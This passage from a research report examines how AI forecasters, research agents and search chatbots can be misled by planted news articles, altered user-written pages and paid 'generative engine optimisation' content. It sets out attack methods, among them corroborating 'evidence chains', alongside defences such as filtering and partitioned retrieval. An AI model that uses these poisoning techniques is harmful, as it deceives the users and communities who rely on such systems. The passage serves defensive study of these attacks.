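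Commercial models show a similar pattern, although outsiders cannot examine their training data. Nine people compared pairs of answers about China without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They rated the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers were also more favourable to governments in the local language where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this last result is a correlation, and the countries differ in many ways besides press freedom. A repeat with GPT-5.5, described in Good Authority, showed the same pattern.

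None of these experiments tested a crisis monitor, and a model whose answers praise a government may still report a riot correctly. But the results give a monitor's operators a reason to ask the same question in several languages and compare the answers. Operators can't safely skip this comparison by choosing a model adapted for the "right" country. Kamińska and Klynina's *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four related open models on ten Russian wartime narratives. When the questions were in Russian, answers from the model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted the narratives least, and answers from the one adapted for Russian users rejected them most strongly.

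### Blocking sites and judging articles

The simplest defence is a blocklist of known propaganda sites. A legal ban alone does not keep such sites out of chatbots. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that most chatbots still gave users access to Russian state media that the EU had sanctioned. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the contested claim hardly differed (10 and 13 of 34), and the test was too small to detect a modest effect. The Pravda network also keeps adding new web addresses, as Techdirt notes, so any list soon becomes incomplete.

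In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) measured how much a blocklist misses. They collected 2,183 search results in nine languages, all from January 2024. Trained readers judged whether each page supported one of 20 recurring Russian propaganda narratives and found that 388 (18%) did.

A filter can make two kinds of mistake here. Its *precision* P is the share of the pages it flags that really support a narrative, and its *recall* R is the share of the supporting pages that it flags. The F1 score combines them:

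$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score is 1 for a perfect filter and is low if either precision or recall is low. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because a filter that never flagged anything would classify about 82% of these pages correctly.

The blocklist had a precision of 43% and a recall of 35% (F1 0.39). It missed 251 of the 388 supporting pages, and 69% of the missed pages were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions against Russia had hurt Europe rather than Russia.

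Language models that read the pages did much better. GPT-5.4, the best of those tested, had an F1 of 0.73 on pages in their original language and 0.71 on English translations. On the translations, its precision was 73% and its recall 69%, so roughly a quarter of the pages it flagged were wrong and it missed about three in ten supporting pages. The smaller models often flagged pages that discussed a narrative without endorsing it. People also find this distinction hard, and the readers disagreed on 16% of pages.

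Even with a perfect score, such a filter would not detect lies, because an article can support a Russian narrative and be an honest opinion, or true. An article can also repeat a government's words without supporting any of the 20 narratives. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* estimates that when other Russian outlets repeated a quotation after state-controlled outlets, the state-controlled outlets caused the repetition about 24% of the time. The figure was similar for Echo of Moscow, an independent radio station. A monitor may therefore receive one official's statement twice from outlets with different owners, and neither a blocklist nor a propaganda filter is designed to detect that.

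### What filtering removes

Developers can also filter text before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), by Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, describes an open model for 34 European languages. Before training it, the team removed Russian pages from blacklisted sites but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in what remained. They then used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by subject, and deleted every group whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

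The method doesn't require anyone to judge individual articles, and it removes propaganda from sites that aren't on any list. But it must also remove accurate reporting in Russian on the same subjects, including work by independent journalists and witnesses' accounts of attacks. A model trained on the remaining text may be less able to recognise the places and armed groups that matter to a conflict monitor. It would also have less information for checking a false article returned by a search.

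At the retrieval stage, a monitor can keep a doubtful source and give it little weight, which preserves information that a blocklist would discard. For example, Russia's defence ministry may announce the capture of a village whether or not its troops are there, so the announcement is very weak evidence. If the same ministry admitted losing a village, that would be strong evidence, since it has little reason to invent a defeat.

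## One fabricated news article and AI forecasting systems

Researchers can measure how much a doubtful article changes a model's answers by planting one and comparing the answers with and without it. Two studies did this in the autumn of 2026 with AI forecasters, systems that read the news and estimate how likely an event is. These are probably the published tests that most resemble an attack on an AI crisis monitor.

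### How an AI forecaster turns news into a probability

An AI forecasting system starts with a question that has a deadline, such as whether a government will fall by June. In a typical design, a language model writes several search queries, and a search program returns the best-matching articles published before the day of the forecast. The model rates each article's relevance, discards the least relevant and summarises the rest. It then reasons through the evidence several times, producing a probability each time, and the system reports the median (middle) value.

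The strongest systems search more widely. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents, each a language model that chooses its own searches, research the question separately and give a probability. A supervisor model runs more searches to settle disagreements between them and can revise the result. A formula then moves the answer away from 50%, because models tend to be too cautious. The company xAI took a simpler approach, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds). It let its Grok model search the web and X, ran it eight times and averaged the forecasts.

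Researchers usually score forecasters with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

AI forecasters now do well on such measures. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a continuously updated test. The comparison is indirect, because the human forecasts date from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a direct contest in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by a margin small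 enough to be due to chance. Switching off news search as a defence would make these systems less accurate. On questions from prediction markets, the AIA Forecaster's score improved from 0.116 without search to 0.085 with it.

A crisis monitor built on a language model would do much the same work. Some researchers already apply AI forecasters to wars. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) describes a test in which models predict whether deaths in a conflict over the next two weeks will exceed 130% of their recent level. The predictions are checked against ACLED's records. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave models the news available at 11 moments early in the 2026 Middle East conflict and asked them what would happen next.

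The comparison is limited because a forecasting system estimates what will happen, while a monitoring system has to establish whether something has happened, which a person on the spot could often check. The two studies with planted articles also used questions about subjects such as share prices, sport and elections, and neither took place during a live crisis.

### Small models and 17 million articles

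Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, planted fabricated articles on 500 ForecastBench questions whose answers were already known. Their archive held 17.4 million English news articles from about 10,600 publishers. The forecaster could retrieve only articles that a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before each forecast, which excluded later reports of the result. The hypothetical adversary could publish articles but not see or change the forecaster or its searches. A small language model wrote the planted articles, which looked like ordinary news reports.

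The forecasters also ran on small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3. In the basic Qwen version, one article supporting "yes" raised 56% of the forecasts that had been below 50% to above 50%. Three articles raised 70%, five raised 74% and ten raised 89%. Five articles opposing the forecaster's original answer reversed 69% of the basic version's forecasts and 73% of a more careful version's. For example, the cryptocurrency company Tether did not become insolvent in 2025, but the forecast probability that it would rose from 15% to 95%.

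That change multiplies the odds by about 108. Under the 1/q limit, a change that large would be justified only if the chance of someone planting such a set of articles were below about 1%.

Some forecasts would have changed without any deception. Running the basic forecaster twice on the same archive flipped 12% of its answers. Five neutral articles on the topic moved 30% of its "no" forecasts to "yes", because these small models tended to raise their probabilities when they read more news. Subtracting that 30% from the 74% leaves 44 percentage points that came from what the fabricated articles claimed.

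The careful version's Brier score worsened from 0.18 to 0.37, well above the 0.25 for always answering 50%. But all of these forecasters were poor even before the attack, when the basic version already scored 0.25. Only 15% of the questions turned out "yes", so answering 15% every time would have scored 0.127, better than any of them. A more accurate forecaster might be harder to mislead with a fabricated article.

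The claimed publisher made almost no difference. When Lu and Zhang attributed the same articles to major news agencies, the average forecast rose by 21.5 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for obscure websites and 21.4 for the outlets most common in the archive. An adversary therefore did not need to impersonate Reuters, and the Reuters name probably added little to the effect of a genuine report.

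Stricter selection of articles made the problem worse. The models rated relevance from 1 to 6, and gave fabricated articles an average of 5.8 and genuine ones 3.4, because the fabrications were written for that exact question. The careful version kept at most five highly rated articles. This improved its ordinary accuracy, but fabrications filled an average of 3.7 of those five places, compared with 4.1 of up to ten in the basic version. It also had instructions to be sceptical of single-source reports, but five fabricated articles that agree look like several sources.

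### When newer models read the article

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, ran a similar attack on five frontier models, from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. They used 183 questions about share prices and 308 others, mostly from prediction markets on sport, politics and the economy. They separately measured the effect of a fabricated article in a model's input and how often a system's own search retrieves one.

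For the first measurement, they placed one fabricated article above four genuine passages. Forecasting systems that search once and answer once then reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts that had opposed the article, and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts. Across models, the rates ranged from 75% to 97% for share-price forecasts and from 73% to 77% for prediction-market forecasts. Forecasts about politics were the easiest to manipulate (88%) and those about sport the hardest (51%).

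Many share-price forecasts were so close to zero that they could change direction by chance, and 17% reversed in a repeat run with nothing planted. But chance doesn't explain the result, because one fabricated article still reversed 76% of opposing forecasts on 83 questions where the original forecast was large enough to act on.

As a control, Zhang and Stadie replaced the fabricated article with a genuine one that the system had not previously found. The genuine article changed the decision in 22% of share-price forecasts, compared with 64% for the fabricated one. On market questions, the figures were 17% and 52%. Adding an article therefore explains only about a third of the effect. The control does not show that models follow false news more readily than true news, because the genuine articles did not report equally dramatic events directly relevant to the question. A true report of a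 huge fine ought to change a share-price forecast.

The fabricated articles were also more persuasive than average. For the share-price questions, the researchers kept only articles that moved a separate test model in the intended direction. A real adversary could select articles the same way, but one who didn't would probably do worse.

The article had the strongest effect on short-term forecasts. On a set of ForecastBench share-price questions, it reversed 72% of the seven-day forecasts that had contradicted it and 54% of the 30-day ones. Crisis monitors also usually work over short periods, of hours or days.

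### Whether the system finds the article

For the second measurement, Zhang and Stadie added the fabricated article to the archive and let each system search as usual. They used published descriptions to rebuild the AIA Forecaster, which Stadie had helped to design, and xAI's Grok system. The table gives the share of runs in which the system found the article, followed by the share of opposing forecasts that reversed.

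| Questions | Single search: found / reversed | AIA Forecaster: found / reversed | Grok system: found / reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 17% / 33% | 88% / 33% | 90% / 41% |
| Sport | 23% / 16% | 88% / 22% | 85% / 26% |
| Politics | 33% / 31% | 98% / 63% | 97% / 74% |
| Economy | 28% / 30% | 89% / 46% | 83% / 57% |

The two larger systems found the article far more often because they ran many searches with different wording. Searching widely helps them forecast well, but it also makes them likely to pick up a fabrication.

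The overall reversal rate R depends on the exposure e, the reversal rate r₁ when the article is in the input, and the rate r₀ when it isn't:

$$R=e\,r_1+(1-e)\,r_0$$

Across all 183 share-price questions, the best single-search system had an exposure of about 15%, an r₁ of 76% and an r₀ of 20%. Its overall rate was therefore about 28%, only 8 points higher than if it had never found the article. If it had found the article in 90% of runs, the rate would have been about 70%.

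The larger systems did better than that because each agent read the fabrication among about 22 passages instead of five and the systems averaged several forecasts. When the researchers forced the article into the input, the AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of opposing share-price forecasts and the Grok system 60%, compared with 80% for single-search systems using the same three models. This protection almost disappeared when xAI's Grok 4.20 ran the systems, which then reversed 96% and 93% respectively, so a design that protects one model may do little to protect another.

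Putting eight versions of an article in the archive instead of one raised exposure only from 21% to 28%, because the versions competed with one another in the same searches. Four articles that covered the same invented event from different angles raised it from 25% to 59%. A limit on near-identical copies would therefore not stop the more effective kind of flooding.

Exposure was only 5% on questions about whether a price would pass a certain level, because many genuine price reports ranked above the fabrication. In a data void, there would be few genuine reports to outrank a fabrication.

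These exposure figures may not hold on the open web. Each archive was a frozen collection of about 3,000 to 4,500 passages from two weeks of news, whereas a real search engine covers far more pages and ranks them in its own way. The original AIA Forecaster also searched Bridgewater's collection of high-quality news, which the rebuilt version lacked. In a live crisis, genuine reports would also keep arriving and might displace or contradict the fabrication. But a large archive is not enough protection, since Lu and Zhang's forecasters retrieved 84% of the planted articles from a collection of millions. Zhang and Stadie did not test the live web because that would have meant publishing fake financial news.

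### Doubts that do not change the forecast

Zhang and Stadie also showed four of the models each passage on its own and asked whether it was fabricated. The models answered yes for 98% of the fabricated passages, but also for 46% of the genuine ones. The false-alarm rate ranged from 20% for Zhipu's model to 68% for Anthropic's.

By Bayes' rule, such a flag multiplies the odds that a passage is fabricated by 98/46, or about 2.1. If 1% of an archive were fabricated, only about 2% of the flagged passages would be. A model without other sources can't confirm events that happened after its training ended, so true but surprising news can look fabricated. Models did much better when told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, picking the right one 94% of the time, but a monitor in real use wouldn't have that information.

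The models gave the invented event as the reason for 95% of single-search forecasts. Only 6% of the explanations questioned whether the event was real, even though the instructions had warned that evidence might be unreliable and told the models to weigh it critically.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found much the same in an independent experiment with a small model trained for forecasting. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, they added one misleading article to the model's input for each of 489 questions. On 81% of the questions, the model adopted the article's claim and cited the article. On another 15%, it mentioned the article but did not adopt its claim. Someone reading the model's explanations could therefore usually see which article had changed the forecast, but would still have to check whether the article was true.

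In 29% of the runs with a forced article, the AIA Forecaster's supervisor noted that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the system uses the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor is highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. Doubt about a source normally makes a forecaster less confident, so this rule tends to discard forecasts that reflect such doubt. When the system ran its own searches, the supervisor overrode the agents in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of those it moved the forecast towards the fabrication.

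Zhang and Stadie suggest automatically discounting any event that only one source reports. They have not tested this rule, and it would also discount a real crisis that only one reporter had reached.

### Two articles that contradict each other

An adversary may only want to make a forecast too uncertain to use. To test this, Zhang and Stadie added two fabricated articles with opposite implications to the input for 41 share-price questions. Without any fabricated articles, 68% of the forecasts were too small to act on. That figure fell to 30% with one fabricated article and to 31% with two contradictory ones.

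The second article did take away the adversary's control over the forecasts. Forecasts followed the first article's direction in 86% of cases when it was alone and in 44% when the second was also present. In one example, the two articles described an invented supply deal and an invented lawsuit involving the chipmaker Texas Instruments. One model forecast a rise of 4.0% when the deal came first in its input and a fall of 6.5% when the lawsuit came first. The order usually mattered much less. Although 83% of the models' explanations mentioned that the articles conflicted, none expressed uncertainty about the direction.

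The instructions may be partly responsible. They required a single number and prohibited refusals, so the model could not give a range or answer "unconfirmed". It could still have forecast a change close to zero, but a crisis monitor should have better ways to express doubt. Contradictory reports are common in real emergencies, and the models evidently detected the contradiction, so a monitor could use a separate prompt to check for contradictions and show the result to its staff.

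### Why average accuracy hides the harm

On the share-price questions, the forecasters predicted the right direction 48% of the time without the fabricated article and 52% with it, a difference that could be chance. But accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed in the wrong direction, and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed in the right one. These changes roughly cancelled out because the article happened to point in the right direction on 96 of the 183 questions. A user who traded on the forecasts would mostly have been following the adversary's guesses.

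If someone invented an attack, the gains and losses would not cancel in the same way, because the inventor knows the attack did not happen. But average accuracy can still hide the damage. If the monitor covers a thousand towns and the adversary targets one, a false alarm there would lower the monitor's overall accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

An attack meant to hide crises could even improve a forecaster's average score. When Lu and Zhang planted five articles supporting "no" on every question, the basic forecaster's Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.217 and the careful version's from 0.184 to 0.177. The answer was "no" to 85% of the questions, so lowering every forecast helped more often than it hurt. Crises are usually rarer than "yes" answers were in this test, so a monitor could have an excellent score even if planted news had stopped it from raising alarms. Its operators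 need to count missed alarms separately from false ones and look especially closely at places where someone has a motive to interfere.

### Filtering out suspected fabrications

Before the forecast, *passage filtering* uses a model to check each retrieved passage and removes those it flags as fabricated. In Zhang and Stadie's test, it removed 99.7% of the invented articles and cut the reversal rate from 74% to 23%, close to the rate with no article in the input.

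The filter also discarded 34% of all genuine passages and 47% of the genuine new articles used as controls. On days without an attack, turning the filter on changed 27% of decisions, compared with 18% when the researchers reran the system without it. Of the forecasts that had been large enough to act on, only 37% remained large enough and kept the same direction with the filter on. The researchers found no measurable loss of accuracy, but short-term share-price forecasts are so close to guesswork that a loss of a few points would be hard to detect.

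Losing new articles matters more to a crisis monitor. If only one reporter has written about a massacre, a filter with that error rate has a 47% chance of removing the report. With three reports, the chance of losing them all would be about 10% if the errors were independent. It is probably higher, since whatever makes the event seem implausible in one report is likely to appear in all three.

The filter was much weaker against genuine articles with a single altered fact. It removed only 35% of them, and 32% of opposing forecasts reversed with or without it. Completely invented articles reversed more opposing forecasts, 74% without a filter, but mostly true articles are much harder to recognise. For instance, changing which side fired first in a report of a real clash might be enough to mislead a conflict monitor.

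Filters that look for machine-written text had a similar weakness. Lu and Zhang tested one that removed all the original fabrications and 5% of genuine articles. After a simple change to how the model generated the fabrications, most got past the filter, and they flipped 67% of forecasts.

### Partitioned retrieval and the median

Another defence limits the damage from fabrications that get in. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, divide retrieved passages into separate groups, have a model answer from each group alone, and combine the answers. One malicious passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. For some questions, they can prove that the final answer will be right whatever the malicious passage contains. They could prove this for 38% of one set of news questions, in an evaluation that focused on one malicious passage in ten.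 They point out that no such method can work unless useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones.

Zhang and Stadie adapted the idea as *partitioned retrieval*. They divided the archive into eight parts, ran the forecaster once on each, and reported the median. In an invented example, the eight runs put the probability of an attack at 5, 8, 10, 10, 12, 15, 20 and 25%. The median is the average of the middle two, or 11%. If a fabrication changes one of the 10% answers to 95%, the median rises only to 13.5%, while the mean rises from about 13% to 24%. If fabrications change five of the eight answers to 95%, the median also rises to 95%.

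When one planted article reached only one of the eight runs, 14% of opposing forecasts reversed, compared with 82% when it reached all eight. This comparison favours the defence, because an article does not normally reach every run of an undefended system. When the systems ran their own searches on the ForecastBench questions, the rate fell from 22% for a single search to 14%.

The defence limits the reach of each article, but an adversary can publish several. Four articles that covered the invented event from different angles largely defeated the defence, raising the share of runs that found at least one of them from 14% to 36% and the reversal rate from 15% to 38%.

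Lu and Zhang tested a version that makes a separate forecast from each retrieved article, plus one from no articles, and reports the median. One fabricated article flipped 18% of the "no" forecasts, not far above the rate from random variation. Five flipped 52%, because most of the roughly seven forecasts were then based on fabricated articles. On ordinary questions, this version improved the weak forecaster's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, because the model no longer raised its probability just from reading more articles.

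Partitioning had drawbacks for the larger system. Without an attack, it changed 21% of the system's decisions, while simply repeating eight unpartitioned runs changed 9%. It also cut the system's response to a genuine new article by about a third. A true exclusive, like a lone fabrication, is in only one part of the archive, so it has little effect on the median. The same would often be true of the first report of a real crisis.

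### Using both defences

Zhang and Stadie then applied the filter inside each of the eight parts. The table shows the share of opposing forecasts that reversed. When they reran the undefended eight-run system with nothing planted, 9% reversed.

| Planted in the archive | Partitioning alone | Partitioning and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invented article | 15.4% | 10.6% |
| 4 invented articles, different angles | 38.5% | 10.6% |
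| 1 genuine article with an altered fact | 11.5% | 6.3% |
| 4 versions of the altered article | 16.7% | 7.1% |
| 8 versions | 18.5% | 14.3% |
| 16 versions | 25.9% | 17.9% |

The defences complement each other against small attacks. The filter removes nearly all the invented articles, and partitioning keeps the few altered ones that pass from reaching most of the runs. But with 16 altered versions, enough got past the filter to reach most of the runs on 38% of the questions.

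The 16-version attack beat the combination by a rule the researchers had fixed in advance. However, the evidence comes from only 42 questions, and the difference between 17.9% and the 9% in a plain rerun could be chance. The attack did change clearly more decisions than a rerun did, 17% against 9%. It is safer to conclude that the protection weakens as the number of altered articles grows than that it fails at exactly 16.

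The combination had drawbacks even when no fabricated article was planted. It discarded 39% of genuine passages and changed 29% of decisions, whereas a rerun changed 9%. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%. Each forecast took 48 calls to a model, whereas a single-search forecaster needs one. For a crisis monitor, having fewer forecasts to act on could be a worse problem than the computing cost.

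Dividing an archive also requires control over it, which a system that searches the open web does not have. Zhang and Stadie conclude that, of the defences they tested, such systems can use only the filter. Lu and Zhang made a separate forecast from each retrieved article, which requires no control over the archive and so would be possible with web search. This method would still fail if most of the results were planted.

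### Publisher allow-lists

An *allow-list* admits only articles from approved publishers. Lu and Zhang tested a list of the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their archive. It blocked every fabrication that carried an obscure publisher's name and did not reduce the forecaster's ordinary accuracy. But the list checked only the publisher's name in the data, which an adversary could fake. When the same articles carried the names of approved publishers, they flipped 77% of forecasts, as many as without the list.

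For an allow-list to be reliable, the system would have to check where each article came from, for example by collecting it directly from the publisher's website or verifying a digital signature. Even then, approved sources can carry false reports. Zhang and Stadie note that an adversary could publish through paid press-release services, which an allow-list might well include. The false AP tweet and the Myrnohrad edit also came from sources that most allow-lists would include.

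Restricting sources to the most frequent publishers probably didn't measurably worsen the forecasts because the questions were about elections, football leagues and cryptocurrency companies, which large outlets cover well. In a besieged district, the same restriction could exclude the only newspaper and every witness who posts independently. ACLED's vetted local partners are a better, if expensive, model for such places.

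### Finding the article that decides the answer

A monitor could also test how much its forecast depends on any one article by rerunning it with each article removed in turn, which takes ten extra runs for ten articles. If removing one new article makes an alert disappear, someone should check that article before the monitor warns the public.

Sarfati and colleagues ran a similar test to study how forecasters use genuine evidence. Removing one article changed the forecast by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases, or 35%. A monitor that called for a check after every such change would overwhelm its staff, so it would need to reserve checks for cases where removing an article changes whether an alert goes out. In 107 of the 460 cases the model's written reasoning did not change, so reading the explanation cannot replace running the test.

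This test would not catch fabrications that support one another, since removing one would leave the others. The monitor would have to group the articles that might share an origin and remove each group as a whole, which would require information about where the articles came from.

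## Editable web pages and AI research agents

An adversary can also reach an AI system by adding a sentence to a page the system already reads, without publishing an article. Searches often return discussion threads, video pages and wikis, which anyone can edit or comment on. Research agents are AI systems that run many searches and write a long report with citations. They rely on such pages more than a reader would expect from their long source lists.

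### Why many searches find the same pages

A research agent uses a language model to divide the user's question into smaller ones and write search queries for each. The model reads the results, often writes further queries to fill gaps, and then combines what it found into a report. OpenAI and Google offer such agents under the name Deep Research. An analyst could ask one what is happening in a border region, and a crisis-monitoring system could submit the same question automatically every hour.

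Running dozens of searches may not protect the report from a single bad page, because the queries all concern the same subject and a search engine often ranks the same popular pages near the top whatever the exact wording. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* by putting 176 questions on 11 subjects to three open research agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink. They chose subjects on which people often want other people's advice, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a contract.

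User-written pages made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved, and over half of these pages were on Reddit. On at least 10 of the 11 subjects, each agent retrieved the same user-written page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in one product comparison. An adversary can find these recurring pages by trying a few likely questions in advance, without knowing what the user will ask or how the agent will phrase its searches.

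The researchers also counted the citations in reports by two commercial agents. User-written pages received 12.1% of the citations from Google's agent, but only 3 of the 748 from OpenAI's. The agents may have used more of these pages than they cited. The researchers did not attack either agent, because that would have meant planting false material on the live web.

### What one altered page did

For the open agents, Zhang and colleagues intercepted the search results instead. They picked the user-written page that each agent had retrieved most often on a subject, and added about 13 words to its snippet in the results to recommend an invented product or business. The attack had no effect if the agent's searches did not return that page.

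| Outcome | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved the altered page | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Report cited it | 61% | 55% | 34% |
| Report named the invented product | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| Report named it, counting only runs that retrieved the page | 51% | 49% | 38% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of reports cited the planted text. The detailed results show that this range, from the last row of the table, excludes every run that missed the page.

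Altering three pages instead of one raised the overall rate to between 33% and 46%. In another test, the agents read whole Reddit threads, and the planted text made up at most 4% of what they retrieved. They still named the product in 30% to 53% of the runs in which they retrieved an altered thread.

How often the agents were misled depended heavily on the subject. In runs that retrieved the altered page, the agents named an invented roadside assistance company 45% to 100% of the time and an invented cryptocurrency at most 30% of the time. No agent retrieved an altered page about weight-loss supplements, probably because health authorities and similar sites filled the search results. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so current agents may be harder to mislead.

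### Blocking and screening user-written pages

Blocking eight user-written sites stopped the attack. It reduced the number of pages that Co-STORM retrieved per question from 12.5 to 10.2, but the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that blocking makes reports worse. They argue that the score, which a language model assigned, mostly reflects how well the agent writes and is hardly affected by the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, but they did not measure the loss. The loss is easier to see for a crisis monitor, because many witnesses post on the blocked sites.

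Software that looks for unnatural text did not help, because the planted sentences were more fluent than real people's posts. Having a language model screen every user-written page would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, but the researchers did not test how accurate the screening would be.

They also compared altered reports with clean ones and found them very similar. An altered report resembled the clean report on the same question more than clean reports on different questions resembled one another. The similarity between two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer standard. In any case, a monitor under attack has no clean report for comparison.

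### Posts on the live web

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published articles about harmless invented subjects on the live web. They tested ten commercial AI search services, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and the Chinese chatbot Doubao. After they posted articles about an invented concept on sites that these services often cited, eight of the ten cited the articles within seven days.

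Once a service began citing the articles, it cited them in 63% of its answers on average, and 32% of the answers repeated a distinctive detail from them. On a subject that people had already discussed widely, the figures were 19% and 4%. This fits the idea that existing coverage crowds out planted material, although the subjects also differed in other ways. The choice of site also mattered. A single article on a frequently cited site appeared in answers, while the services cited none of 40 posts on a self-hosted blog within a week.

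Liu and colleagues also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented scientific technique. The firm published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and an hour later Doubao cited one and repeated its invented details. This single purchase shows that the method can work, but not how often. Such firms call their trade *generative engine optimisation* (GEO). It means getting clients mentioned in AI answers, and much of it is ordinary marketing.

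### The Apollo-9 wristband

China's state broadcaster, CCTV, demonstrated the dishonest version in its annual consumer rights programme on 15 March 2026. An industry insider invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and entered its supposed features, including "quantum entanglement sensing", into GEO software bought online, according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026).

City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) reports that the software first published two articles, and two hours later an AI model repeated their claims when the insider asked about the Apollo-9 by name. Over the next three days, the software published 11 more articles, including fake expert reviews, industry rankings and user testimonials. Two models then listed the Apollo-9 when asked to recommend a smart health bracelet.

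The second result is more impressive because the general question put the wristband in competition with real products, whereas the invented name was a data void. But this was a demonstration for television, and the account does not give the number of models or questions for which the wristband failed to appear. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that ByteDance said such systems had not affected Doubao, and Alibaba said they did not affect its Qwen model's core reasoning.

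The head of one GEO firm told reporters that the key was to build an "evidence chain", so that an AI system that compared sources would find them in agreement. An attacker can thus use corroboration, the usual defence against a false report, to make one more convincing.

In June, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found that firms were still selling similar services after the broadcast, under milder names such as "source management". Pentzek's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (2026) describes China's voluntary standards, which now cover contracts, pricing and manipulation. An economist quoted by Cheng proposed an official list of trusted sources. The list might keep out claims about fake wristbands, but a government that controlled it could also exclude reports of a riot or an outbreak.

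### When the planted evidence seems to agree

The Apollo-9 case prompted a more systematic test, HAE-GEO, which Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. They added 770 planted pages promoting 154 invented brands to a collection of 72,039 real web pages. Ten AI agents then answered 120 questions about products such as sunscreen, power banks and children's shoes. The agents could search the collection and open pages for up to ten rounds.

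The researchers presented each false claim in three ways, using the same number of pages each time. The first used personal or community posts that simply asserted the claim. The second placed it inside plausible guides, rankings or reviews. The third used ratings, certificates, test reports and customer feedback on different pages that all seemed to support it. Early versions of the third used words such as "official" and "certified" so often that the agents treated the pages as suspicious. The final pages used these words sparingly and varied their wording.

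The table shows how often agents that had seen an invented brand then recommended it, even weakly. The three figures are for the bare claim, the claim in a plausible context and the apparently corroborated claim. The cautious instructions were to distrust unfamiliar brands, look for independent sources and watch for false corroboration.

| Model | Standard instructions | Cautious instructions |
|---|---|---|
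| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 / 39 / 52% | 17 / 20 / 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 / 48 / 47% | 33 / 49 / 43% |
| Kimi K3 | 38 / 32 / 36% | 11 / 24 / 19% |
| GLM-5.2 | 55 / 50 / 61% | 34 / 48 / 39% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59 / 64 / 65% | 55 / 52 / 47% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 44 / 38 / 40% | 30 / 35 / 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 / 45 / 32% | 25 / 25 / 23% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 60 / 59 / 69% | 36 / 43 / 60% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53 / 68 / 65% | 27 / 37 / 48% |
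| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36 / 38 / 44% | 19 / 31 / 38% |
| Average | 43 / 48 / 51% | 29 / 36 / 39% |

Each figure for a single model appears to come from about 60 runs, so a difference of ten points between two models could be due to chance. The averages are more reliable, and they rise as the apparent support increases.

The agents also became worse at recognising what was wrong with the evidence. Another model scored how well they did this from 0 to 2, and with standard instructions the average fell from 1.02 for the bare claim to 0.33 for the corroborated one. Bi and colleagues call this the "corroboration trap". Cautious instructions raised the scores, but the scores still fell by about half a point between the simplest presentation and the most elaborate.

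### More checking, less correction

Bi and colleagues also recorded how often agents checked a brand, counting a check only if the agent searched for independent information about the brand and then opened a new page that had not been planted. Agents did this in about 2% of runs with standard instructions and 17% with cautious ones. The cautious instructions changed the rate at which agents were fooled much less, cutting it by about a third for the bare claim and a quarter for the corroborated one. Cautious agents checked equally often at all three levels, so less checking does not explain why the corroborated claims fooled them more.

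The strict definition probably misses some useful checks. An invented brand has no genuine pages, so an agent that looked for them, found none and dropped the brand might not count as having checked.

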